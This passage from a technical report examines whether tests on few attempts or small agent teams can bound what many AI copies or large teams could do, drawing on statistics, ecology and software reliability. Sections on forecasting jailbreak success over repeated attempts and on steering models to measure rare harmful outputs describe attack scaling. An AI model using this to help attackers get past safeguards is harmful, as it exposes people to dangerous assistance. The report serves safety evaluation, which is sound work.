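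Putting this bound on p into the formula for N copies gives an upper bound on their chance of success:

1 − 0.05^(N/n).

The table shows the bound after 300 failed attempts.

| Copies (N) | N/n | Upper bound on success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.017 | 4.9% |
| 30 | 0.1 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 0.33 | 63.2% |
| 300 | 1 | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 99.995% |

Only N/n matters. This is the extrapolation ratio, because n independent attempts amount to a test of n copies. To keep the bound at 5%, the tester needs 0.05^(N/n) to be at least 0.95, which means

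n ≥ N × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 N.

Supporting a claim about 1,000 copies therefore requires 58,400 failed attempts, and a claim about 10,000 requires 584,000. At $10 an attempt, roughly the average cost of AISI's long hacking runs, the larger test would cost $5.8 million for a single task, while the attacker would spend $100,000. This kind of evidence can't support extrapolation, because the tester has to run about 58 times as many copies as the attacker.

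Real tests are much smaller. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how developers report tests with no successes. In the documents it selected, Anthropic counted the tasks its model solved within 30 attempts, and the tests in a Gemini report allowed between 5 and 30 attempts per challenge. If a model fails a task 30 times, the upper bound is 9.5% on the chance that one copy succeeds and 95% on the chance that at least one of 30 copies does.

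The 58 N rule assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for every attempt, in both the test and the attack. A bound measured with one harness therefore doesn't apply to a better one.

A long run of identical results can be less convincing if the tests may not be independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies this for software, where the dangerous event is a failure. A run without failures could mean that the software is reliable or that the tests keep repeating one another. As tests without failures accumulate, the second explanation can become more plausible and lower the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below a given bound. This doesn't happen if the assessor initially gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. For AI, the equivalent is giving some probability to the model being unable to do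 the task at all.

### Why adding tasks doesn't replace adding attempts

Developers usually test a model on many tasks. Suppose a tester makes two attempts at each task in a very large set. The table compares two sets that would give the same results.

| | Set A: p = 0 on half, 0.2 on half | Set B: p = 0.05 on 80%, 0.3 on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in two attempts | 82% of tasks | 82% of tasks |
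| One success | 16% | 16% |
| Two successes | 2% | 2% |
| Solved by 10 copies | 44.6% | 51.5% |
| Solved by 100 copies | 50.0% | 99.5% |

We could distinguish set A from set B by making a third attempt at each task, because all three attempts would succeed on 0.40% of the tasks in set A and 0.55% in set B. Adding a million more tasks with only two attempts each wouldn't reveal the difference.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that this problem is general. Their argument runs as follows.

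1. Each task has its own p, drawn from an unknown distribution. The tester makes n attempts at each task and counts the successes.
2. The share of tasks with exactly c successes is the average of C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n − c) over the distribution. Multiplied out, this expression contains no power of p higher than p^n.
3. With unlimited tasks, the tester learns these shares exactly. They determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^n, which are the first n moments of the distribution, and nothing more.
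4. The share of tasks that k copies all fail is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves powers of p up to p^k.
5. If k is at most n, the tester has every moment needed. If k is larger, some are missing, and distributions with the same first n moments can give different answers.

The identified interval is the range of answers that fit the data equally well. In the example with two attempts per task, 100 copies could solve anywhere from 50% to 99.99% of the tasks. Set A is at the bottom of this range because it contains as many impossible tasks as the results allow.

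More attempts per task narrow the interval but generally don't close it. Singh and Singh give two distributions that produce identical results with 64 attempts per task. In one, p (a single attempt's chance of success) is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the failure rate at k copies is 1/(k + 1). In the other, p takes as few as 33 values, all above zero, so the failure rate eventually falls exponentially. With 1,000 copies, both failure rates are about 0.1%. With 10,000, about one task in 10,000 remains unsolved under the even spread, compared with about one in 100 million under the 33 values.

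Even if we know that failure follows a power law and know its exponent, tests on a few copies don't determine the failure rate of many. Singh and Singh construct another pair with identical results at 64 attempts and the same exponent, but with failure rates that eventually differ by a factor of five.

The theorem applies to tasks drawn from a larger pool. For a fixed list of tasks, each task's results give an estimate of its own p, but if a task has no successes in n attempts, its results only put an upper bound of about 3/n on p.

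### What 16 or 64 attempts leave open

Singh and Singh measured the size of the problem using the data Brown and colleagues released, which has 10,000 attempts for each task. They treated each task's observed success rate as its true p, then worked out what a tester could conclude about 1,000 copies from unlimited tasks of the same kind but only 16 or 64 attempts at each. The table gives failure rates, meaning the share of tasks no copy solves.

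| Model and tasks | Failure with 16 copies | Failure with 1,000 copies | Interval from 16 attempts | Interval from 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, harder maths (MATH) | 33.1% | 6.73% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.63% to 6.83% |
| Llama-3-70B, harder maths (MATH) | 19.3% | 3.14% | 0.003% to 7.55% | 3.08% to 3.19% |
| Llama-3-70B, school maths | 0.80% | 0.214% | 0.214% to 0.476% | 0.214% |
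| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 84.2% | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

For the 70B model on MATH, 16 attempts per task leave the failure rate uncertain by a factor of about 2,600. Sixty-four attempts narrow the uncertainty to within 4%, even though the claim covers about 16 times as many copies as were tested.

The school maths result is almost exact because only one problem was hard. The model solved that problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A problem with p = 0.2 fails 64 times in a row less than once in a million, so practically every record of 64 failures comes from the hard problem. The other results closely determine the success rates of the easy problems, so the estimate for the hard one can vary very little. On MATH, several problems of different difficulty contribute to the failures, and the counts can't separate them as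 well.

The share of failures from problems with p between 1/k and 1/n is a poor guide to the uncertainty, even though n attempts usually miss these problems and k copies usually solve them. That share was 100% in school maths, where the interval was narrowest, and 13% for the 70B model on MATH. When Singh and Singh kept the nine hard tasks fixed in a synthetic test and changed only the easy ones, the relative width of the interval at 64 attempts varied by a factor of more than 10^16. A tester therefore has to compute the interval from the complete results.

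The narrow intervals also depend on knowing the shares exactly, which takes unlimited tasks. Singh and Singh provide a cruder bound for a real, limited sample. Suppose standard methods put the share of all tasks in the pool that would fail n attempts between a and b, with 95% confidence. For any k of at least n, the share that k copies fail then lies between

a^(k/n) and b.

The upper limit on the failure rate holds because extra copies can't undo a success. The lower limit assumes that every task has the same chance of success per attempt. For the 70B model on MATH, with 128 tasks and 16 attempts at each, the typical range for 1,000 copies is practically zero to 27.5%. A safety claim needs a high lower limit, and this one is too low to support it.

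The bound is more useful when every attempt at every task fails. With m tasks and n attempts at each, the one-sided 95% lower limit is a = 0.05^(1/m), so N copies fail on at least 0.05^(N/(nm)) of the pool. This is the single-task formula with the total number of attempts, nm, in place of n. So 584 failures at each of 100 tasks support the same 5% limit for 1,000 copies as 58,400 failures at one task. More tasks help here because all-zero results leave little room for p to vary.

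This 5% is an average over the pool, though, so 1,000 copies could still be certain to solve one task in 20. An attacker who can choose the task will look for one of those.

### Unseen tasks and unseen butterflies

Ecologists face a similar problem when they predict how many new species a longer expedition would find. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet had spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher what another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. A later formula by Good and Toulmin adds and subtracts these counts in turn,

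118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + …,

and predicts 75 new species. Species caught only once matter most, since they suggest that others of similar rarity are still missing.

Solving a task for the first time is like observing a new species. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2015) includes a version of the problem in which each species has its own chance of appearing in each sample, which matches repeated attempts at a set of tasks.

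For an expedition t times as long as the original, the formula multiplies the count of species caught i times by t^i. This works well up to t = 1. At t = 2, or four more years, the formula predicts 8,388 new species from Corbet's counts of species caught up to 15 times. Leaving out the species caught exactly 15 times changes the prediction to −188,220.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the formula by shrinking the large terms. Their method predicts reliably up to a t proportional to the logarithm of the sample size, whatever the distribution of species, so going from a thousand specimens to a million only doubles the range. They also prove that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor. *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019) derives how fast the best possible error shrinks as the sample grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a hundred times as much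 data reduces the typical error by a factor of 10 at t = 1, but by a factor of only 1.6 at t = 9.

This is consistent with Singh and Singh's theorem that an interval usually remains once k exceeds n. The species results show how large the error can get in the worst case, but some distributions, like the one for school maths, are far easier.

According to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026), predictions beyond the logarithmic range need an extra assumption about rare species, such as a power-law tail. Eriksson also distinguishes how much one *could* discover from how much one *will* discover in a given time. Without a lower limit on how rare a species can be, nobody can estimate the total number of species, because any number of them might be too rare to have appeared. Likewise, test results alone can't show that a model is safe no matter how many copies run, so a safety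 claim has to specify a number of copies.

Predicting only the next observation is much easier. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets upper bounds on the chance that the next test will show a type of failure nobody has seen yet. The bounds stay valid however long testing continues, but each one covers only a single test, not the next 10,000 together.

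All these predictions can fail if discoveries come in clusters. Eriksson imagines that all the animals live in the same cave, so an expedition finds either all of them or none. A new tool or a better prompt could similarly make many tasks solvable at once, and no one could predict this from the earlier attempts.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

Engineers found the limits of testing decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Some aircraft systems had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses the same formula for repeated trials, with p as the chance that the software fails on one input. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission, its first failure will take 10 billion hours of testing on average, which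 is more than a million years on one machine or 114 years on 10,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that software runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

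t₀/(t₀ + t).

A thousand hours without failure therefore gives only an even chance of another thousand without failure. Similarly, after n failed attempts at a dangerous task, the probability that the next N copies all fail is about n/(n + N). Raising this to 95% takes 19 N failed attempts. That is fewer than 58 N because the 95% is a single overall probability, not 95% confidence that the chance of any copy succeeding is below 5%. The number of attempts needed still grows in proportion to N.

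AI testers have one advantage, which is that a claim about 10,000 copies is far easier to support by testing than one about 10 billion hours. If an attempt costs one cent, 584,000 attempts cost less than $6,000. Brute-force testing is therefore practical for short, cheap tasks, but not for tasks that take days or need a laboratory.

When testers can run more tests, doubts about the tests themselves matter more. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible since their earlier paper, but that engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the test harness and the check on the results. Suppose a tester thinks a model's chance of success on each attempt is equally likely to be 1% or zero, and sees a 2% chance that the scoring program misses every success. After 1,000 recorded failures,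 the chance that the model can do the task is about 2%. More failures would barely reduce it, because a broken scoring program would record failures even if the model succeeded.

### What prior knowledge can add

Testers know more than the counts: they also know something about the model and often what a task requires. Littlewood and Strigini accept this in principle. They conclude that claiming very high reliability after a feasible amount of testing requires strong beliefs at the start, and that those beliefs need a scientific basis.

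A cautious version of this approach doesn't require a complete set of beliefs. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) find the worst case across a collection of possible prior beliefs. Suppose an assessor states only the probability, before testing, that the model can't do the task at all (p = 0). The table gives the worst-case chance, after 1,000 failed attempts, that at least one further copy succeeds.

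| Prior belief that p = 0 | With 1,000 more copies | With 10,000 more copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 90% | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 0.72% |

These figures are much lower than the bounds from counts alone, but most of the reassurance about 10,000 copies comes from the prior belief. An assessor who is 90% sure that the model can't do the task already puts the risk at no more than 10%, and a thousand failures lower that only to 7.3%.

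The prior belief needs its own evidence, and the best evidence is a reason why p should be exactly zero, such as a token limit far too low for the task. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue similarly that good software development practice is evidence that a program may have no faults at all, not that its failure rate is below some particular small number. Similarly, evidence that a model lacks a necessary piece of knowledge supports p = 0 far better than it supports p = 0.00001.

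A record of earlier models that all lacked a dangerous ability is weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion and sees a development method succeed in all n uses should expect the next use to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). If ten earlier models all lacked the ability, the formula gives an 11/12, or 92%, chance that the next one lacks it too. This is optimistic, because the formula assumes the models are similar, but developers build each one to be more capable than the last.

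Testers can also make each failure more informative by giving the model more help than an attacker could, such as a partial solution. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, a dangerous model would succeed 90% of the time with this help and a safe one 10% of the time. One failure is then as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 failures in a test where those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The approach depends on knowing how often a dangerous model would succeed with the extra help.

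### Breaking a task into steps

Testers who know a task's structure can use a small number of failures to bound the chance of success over many more attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that divide a task into milestones and start the model from a prepared state before each one. The bound depends on whether a failed attempt erases earlier progress. In the paper's example, a model fails ten times at each of four milestones, and each try at a single milestone counts as one attempt. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the model keeps its progress, the same bound covers only ten attempts.

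Their formulas also show how much testing a claim about 10,000 copies would need. Suppose each copy makes one run through four milestones, which gives up to 40,000 milestone attempts in total. The aim is again to show with 95% confidence that the chance of success is at most 5%.

| Type of test | Failures needed |
|---|---|
| Attempts at the whole task | 584,000 |
| Attempts at single milestones, if progress survives a failure | about 114,500 |
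| Attempts at single milestones, if a failure erases all progress | 92 |

The last figure is so small because the success rates multiply. After 23 failures at each milestone, the product of the four rates is at most about one in a million, with 95% confidence. It reaches that maximum when each rate is 3.2%. Completing the task takes four successes in a row, and such a sequence could end in about 40,000 places, so the total chance is at most about 4%.

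A small change in the setting can undo most of this benefit. If copies leave useful progress on a target, as RAND observed, later copies no longer start from the beginning, and the number of failures required rises from 92 towards 114,500. The model might also find a route that skips a milestone.

The calculation also assumes that the success rates measured from prepared states are upper limits for every situation the model meets in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and stress that the tests don't check it. In their example, one hidden factor decides whether all attempts in a campaign succeed or all fail. If that factor is favorable 3.2% of the time, a model passes two milestones 3.2% of the time, whereas multiplying the two success rates would give about 0.1%. The hidden factor might be a prompt that happens to bring out the relevant skill.

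Butler and Finelli describe the same danger in systems that run three separately written programs and take a majority vote. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, the system fails about 300 times as often as calculated. Even then, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

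## How accurate have forecasts from a limited number of attempts been?

Counts of successes are consistent with a wide range of forecasts for large populations, so forecasters narrow the range by assuming that p follows a particular type of distribution across tasks. Researchers can check this assumption by making thousands of attempts at every task, forecasting from a small share of them, and comparing the forecast with the results of all the attempts. Nearly all the published checks use maths problems, programming contests or jailbreaks, where each attempt takes little compute.

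The direction of an error matters as much as its size. If a developer claims that many copies of a model can't do something, the dangerous error is to underestimate their success, because the model will then do better in use than the developer expected. Overestimating it only makes the developer more careful than necessary.

### Why a straight line misleads

The most common method is to plot the success rate against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes and extend the line. Suppose 10 attempts solve 5% of the tasks and 100 attempts solve 20%. The line then reaches 80% at 1,000 attempts and 320% at 10,000. Kazdan and colleagues found that such fits often predicted success rates above 100%, which they had to cap at 100% before measuring the error.

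Plotting the failure rate instead avoids impossible values, but the early trend may still not last. In Kazdan and colleagues' example, the failure rate after k attempts is the sum of two power laws,

A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B, but α is also larger than β. The first term dominates at small k. It also shrinks faster, so the second term determines the failure rate at large k. The table uses 0.9/k + 0.02/k^0.1 as an illustration.

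| Attempts (k) | True failure rate | Line through the first two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.016% |

The line through the early points is wrong by less than a factor of two at 100 attempts and by a factor of 50 at 10,000, and in this case it predicts too much success. If every task had a similar, small chance of success per attempt, the failure rate would fall slowly at first and then exponentially. A line through the early points would then predict too little success, which is the dangerous error.

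A fitted line also looks better supported than it is, because all its points come from the same attempts. On a single task with both successes and failures, the estimate for 5 attempts determines the estimate for 50, so the second point adds no information.

### Fitting the difficulty of the tasks

Kazdan and colleagues model the difficulty of the tasks rather than the curve. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its shape near zero produces a power law in the average failure rate, with a as the exponent. The fit has three steps.

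1. Record the number of attempts and successes on each task.
2. Find the values of a and b that make this record most likely. This is called a Beta-binomial fit, because the successes on a task with a given p follow a binomial distribution.
3. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

Schaeffer and colleagues earlier sorted the tasks' observed success rates into bins and fitted a similar distribution to the bins. When Kazdan and colleagues extended that method to large k, its forecasts were consistently too low. The Beta-binomial fit uses the counts themselves, so no successes in 500 attempts is much stronger evidence of a hard task than no successes in 5.

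Kazdan and colleagues also changed which tasks get the attempts. Each next attempt goes to the task with the fewest successes so far or, if several tie, to the one of those with the fewest attempts. In a simulation with 64 tasks and an average of four attempts at each, this cut the Beta-binomial fit's typical error in forecasts for 1,000 attempts from 0.4 percentage points to 0.2, and the binned method's from 17 points to 5. The simulation suited the Beta-binomial fit because it spread p evenly between 0 and 1, and an even spread is a Beta distribution. On real data, they found it difficult to isolate the benefit of the new sampling rule.

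The researchers tested their method on records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 maths problems, programming problems or harmful requests. They used about 1 to 100 attempts per task to forecast success with 10 to 1,000 attempts. Their method was the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models its squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

Even 10,000 attempts can't measure a success rate p much below 1 in 10,000, so the test provides no information about the tasks that matter most for still larger populations. If the true distribution isn't a Beta distribution, the forecast can also stay wrong however much data the tester collects, because the fit only finds the closest Beta distribution.

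### Predicting 1,000 jailbreak attempts from 100

The most precise published scores come from jailbreaks. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same Beta-binomial fit in a method they call SABER. If p follows a Beta distribution, the average failure rate after N attempts is exactly

Γ(a + b)Γ(b + N) / [Γ(b)Γ(a + b + N)].

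For large N this is close to a constant times N^(−a). The constant depends on b, but it cancels when one failure rate is divided by another. If S is the success rate measured with n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − S)(n/N)^a.

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored version because it starts from a measured rate. Suppose an attack gets a harmful answer to 75% of requests within 100 attempts, and the fitted a is 0.37. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the failure rate by 0.1^0.37, or about 0.43, so failure falls from 25% to 10.7% and success rises to 89.3%. The value 0.37 comes from an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly scrambles and capitalizes letters. The actual forecast for that attack was 89.4%, and the measured success rate was 92.6%.

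Feng and colleagues tested 12 combinations of attack, target model and judge (the classifier that decides whether an answer is harmful), with 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100, an extrapolation ratio of 10, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline. The table shows four of the combinations.

| Attack and target | Measured success | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
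|---|---|---|---|
| Trained suffix, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Scrambled text, GPT-4.1-mini, second judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Scrambled text, Llama-3.1-8B, second judge | 88.0% | 65.4% | 88.9% |
| Rewritten prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

The baseline is easy to beat because it puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N, and so predicts a zero chance of success, however large N is, for any request with no successes in 100 attempts. A better measure of SABER's quality is how its error changes with the amount of data. Its average error fell from 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request to 1.3 points with 200.

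Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and underestimates are the more dangerous error. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this bias but leave its cause to later work. The largest error, 6 points, came from one of the three combinations that failed a test of the Beta assumption. The forecasts for the other two were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, so a poor fit doesn't reliably predict a poor forecast.

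The effect of an error in *a* also grows as the forecast extends further beyond the tested number of attempts. If *a* is wrong by 0.1, the predicted failure rate is wrong by a factor of 1.26 at ten times that number, 1.58 at a hundred times and 2 at a thousand times. The average error of 1.66 points therefore doesn't apply to a forecast for 10,000 attempts.

In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues estimated a most precisely by making about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. This doesn't contradict Singh and Singh's proof that more tasks can't replace more attempts per task, because the simulation drew p from a Beta distribution. A tester who knows the distribution's shape only has to estimate its parameters, and can do that from many tasks with few attempts at each. If the tester assumes the wrong shape, ten attempts per task may not reveal the mistake.

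A plain Beta distribution also rules out impossible tasks, so its forecast always approaches 100% as N grows. Feng and colleagues describe a variant in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed, so the success rate levels off below 100%. That variant is more relevant to an argument that a model is unable to do a task, but a limited number of attempts can't reliably distinguish an impossible task from a very hard one.

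### A forecast that missed by more than a factor of 85

Singh and Singh tested the Beta-binomial fit on Brown and colleagues' data by forecasting the failure rate of 1,000 copies from 64 attempts per task. They again assumed unlimited tasks, so the errors come mostly from the assumed shape of the distribution.

| Model and tasks | Estimated failure rate (95% interval) | Beta-binomial forecast |
|---|---|---|
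| Llama-3-8B, harder maths | 6.56% (5.96% to 7.12%) | 8.73% |
| Llama-3-70B, harder maths | 3.04% (2.68% to 3.37%) | 4.34% |
| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 68.1% (67.0% to 69.1%) | 72.3% |
| Llama-3-70B, school maths (GSM8K) | 0.21% (0.09% to 0.38%) | 0.001% |

On GSM8K, the forecast is less than 1/85 of the interval's lower end. A two-parameter curve can't describe both the 126 easy problems in this set and the one isolated hard one, so it fits the easy ones and puts almost no weight near zero.

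This huge error is in the safe direction, because the forecast overestimates success. It also looks very small in percentage points. The forecast success rate is 99.999% and the estimated rate is 99.79%, so the error would be only 0.2 points on a score like the one Feng and colleagues use.

The three smaller errors are underestimates, which is the dangerous direction. On competitive programming, the fit predicts that 1,000 copies will solve 27.7% of the problems, while Singh and Singh estimate 31.9%. Their estimate gives a small chance of success to the 87 problems that the model never solved in 10,000 attempts. If those problems are impossible for the model, 1,000 copies would solve 28.7%, and the forecast is only one point too low.

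### Forecasting the most dangerous query

When a test has no successes, a Beta-binomial fit forecasts zero successes for any number of copies, because a test with no successes is most likely if the success probability p is zero on every task. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by measuring how close each failure came to being a success.

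A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply. A tester who can see these probabilities can compute the chance that a given query produces a particular harmful sentence, even if that chance is one in a billion and the sentence never appears. Jones and colleagues use these chances to forecast the highest one among many more queries. Their Gumbel-tail method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods.

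1. Compute the probability p for each of m queries and convert it to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, note the share of queries that scored at least as high, from 1/m for the top score to 10/m for the tenth.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share against the score. The maxima of many kinds of data approach a distribution named after the statistician Emil Gumbel, and the tail is then close to such a line.
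4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 10^−9 and the highest is 10^−6. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6, between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%. If the trend holds, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the highest probability is then 10^−4 among 10,000 queries and about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, among 100,000.

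Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, which is 10 to 900 times as many. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

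The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. Most forecasts are therefore roughly right, but some are very wrong, and a developer can't tell in advance which.

Using more test queries improved the forecasts more than choosing a smaller target size did. Averaged over all target sizes, the typical error was a factor of about 100 with 100 test queries and about 20 with 1,000. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts for a target size of 90,000 were no worse than those for 10,000. Much of the error probably comes from noise in ten data points, and a larger test reduces that noise.

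A useful answer can take many forms, so its probability differs from that of one fixed sentence. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points. The forecasts were right about whether that probability would exceed 50% in three-quarters of cases.

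In these experiments, n counts different queries, so they most closely match a population of copies that each get a different prompt. The method doesn't forecast repeated attempts with the same prompt. It also assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones, and Jones and colleagues caution that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

### Measuring rare outputs directly

Testers need less extrapolation if they can measure small probabilities with few samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) with importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided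 by its probability under the altered one.

For example, if half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the original model's chance of a harmful answer is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered model would contain about 250 harmful ones, while 500 from the original would have a 5% chance of containing any.

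Angell and colleagues found that this method matched direct estimates from 10,000 samples while using a tenth to a twentieth as many. The estimate can still be too low if the original model can cause harm in ways that the altered model rarely tries. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the tests used small models that answered single questions without a reasoning mode.

Their direct measurements show that a single answer reveals little. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The first column of figures shows the number of requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token.

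| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by less than a percentage point in the first column and by 47 points in the second.

Wording had a similarly large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, the most effective rewording raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast for copies that all use the same prompt would not account for this effect.

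They also used the estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. But they fitted the forecast to 30% of the queries and tested it on the other 70%, which is only a little more than twice as many. The result therefore supports the estimates of individual probabilities more than it supports long-range forecasts.

Other recent work extends these ideas to models and agents that are harder to test. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) introduces a way to estimate, without access to a model's internals, how often prompts trigger a rare behavior. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to agents and trains them so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of the worst risk score in a large set. This training could make forecasts more reliable for tasks like those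 it used, but an attacker may choose different tasks.

### What carries over to dangerous tasks

Jailbreak tests measure whether a model is willing to give an answer that it may well be able to give. An inability argument depends instead on whether the model has the skill, because it assumes that the attacker has already removed the refusals. The maths and programming results are closer to a test of skill, and the Beta-binomial forecasts for them were mostly off by a few percentage points at 1,000 attempts. Importance sampling probably carries over less well to skill, because altering a model's activations can make it more willing to help but is unlikely to give it an ability it lacks.

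The tests also provide little evidence about very low success rates. In all 12 of Feng and colleagues' combinations, the attack succeeded on at least 72% of requests within 1,000 attempts. A developer making an inability argument has seen almost only failures, and forecasts from such data can vary enormously even if the Beta assumption is correct.

Suppose 100 attempts at each of 100 dangerous tasks produce a single success. A Beta distribution with a = 0.01 and b = 58 and one with a = 1 and b = 9,900 fit this result about equally well, because both predict that 100 attempts per task will solve about 1% of the tasks. With 10,000 copies attempting each task, the first predicts that 5% of the tasks will be solved and the second predicts 50%.

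A developer could check a forecasting method on its own data, for example by predicting the results of 100 attempts from the first ten. Passing that check is encouraging but doesn't validate a forecast for 10,000 attempts, as the sum of two power laws shows. Running 10,000 attempts to check the forecast directly is usually too expensive for long tasks.

All the tests of repeated attempts also used a fixed attack and started each attempt afresh. Forecasts based on such attempts will tend to underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from failures. None of these methods was designed for copies that share their work.

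## Can results from small teams be extended to much larger ones?

Extrapolation is harder for teams than for independent copies, because a team's run is one observation however many agents take part. A hundred agents working alone give a hundred results, which a tester can regroup to estimate how 10 or 50 agents would do. Ignoring half the agents in a team of 100 doesn't show what a team of 50 would have done, because the remaining agents read messages from the ignored ones during the run.

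Testing teams takes more agents than testing individuals, because each team counts as only one trial. If 1,000 agents work alone on a task and all fail, the 95% upper bound on one agent's chance of success is 0.3%. If the same 1,000 agents form ten teams of 100 and every team fails, the bound on a team's chance of success is 26%. Neither result limits what a team of 1,000 could do, because there is no formula for calculating a large team's success rate from a small team's.

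Results from small teams set a lower limit on what a large population can achieve, since an attacker with 10,000 agents can always run 1,000 separate teams of ten. If each team succeeds 1% of the time, at least one of the 1,000 will almost certainly succeed. Tests on small teams can therefore show that a large population is dangerous, but showing that it is safe also requires an assumption about how performance changes with team size.

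### Extending the pandoc scores

The pandoc scores from Zhan and colleagues can be used to check one such assumption, that each doubling of the team adds the same number of points. From one agent to 128, the share of tests passed rose from 33.89% to 50.94%, or 2.44 points per doubling. At that rate, 1,024 agents would pass 58.2%. They actually passed 55.06%, because the last three doublings added only 1.37 points each.

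So the forecast was 3.2 points too high at an extrapolation ratio of eight. A claim about a million agents requires extrapolating over ten more doublings, a ratio of about 1,000. The table extends the scores under four assumptions, all starting from the measured 55.06%.

| Assumption beyond 1,024 agents | 10,000 agents | About a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2.44 points per doubling, as up to 128 agents | 63.1% | 79.4% |
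| 1.37 points per doubling, as from 128 to 1,024 | 59.6% | 68.8% |
| Gains shrink by about 10% with each doubling | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| Score peaks and then falls | 57.4% | 55.0% |

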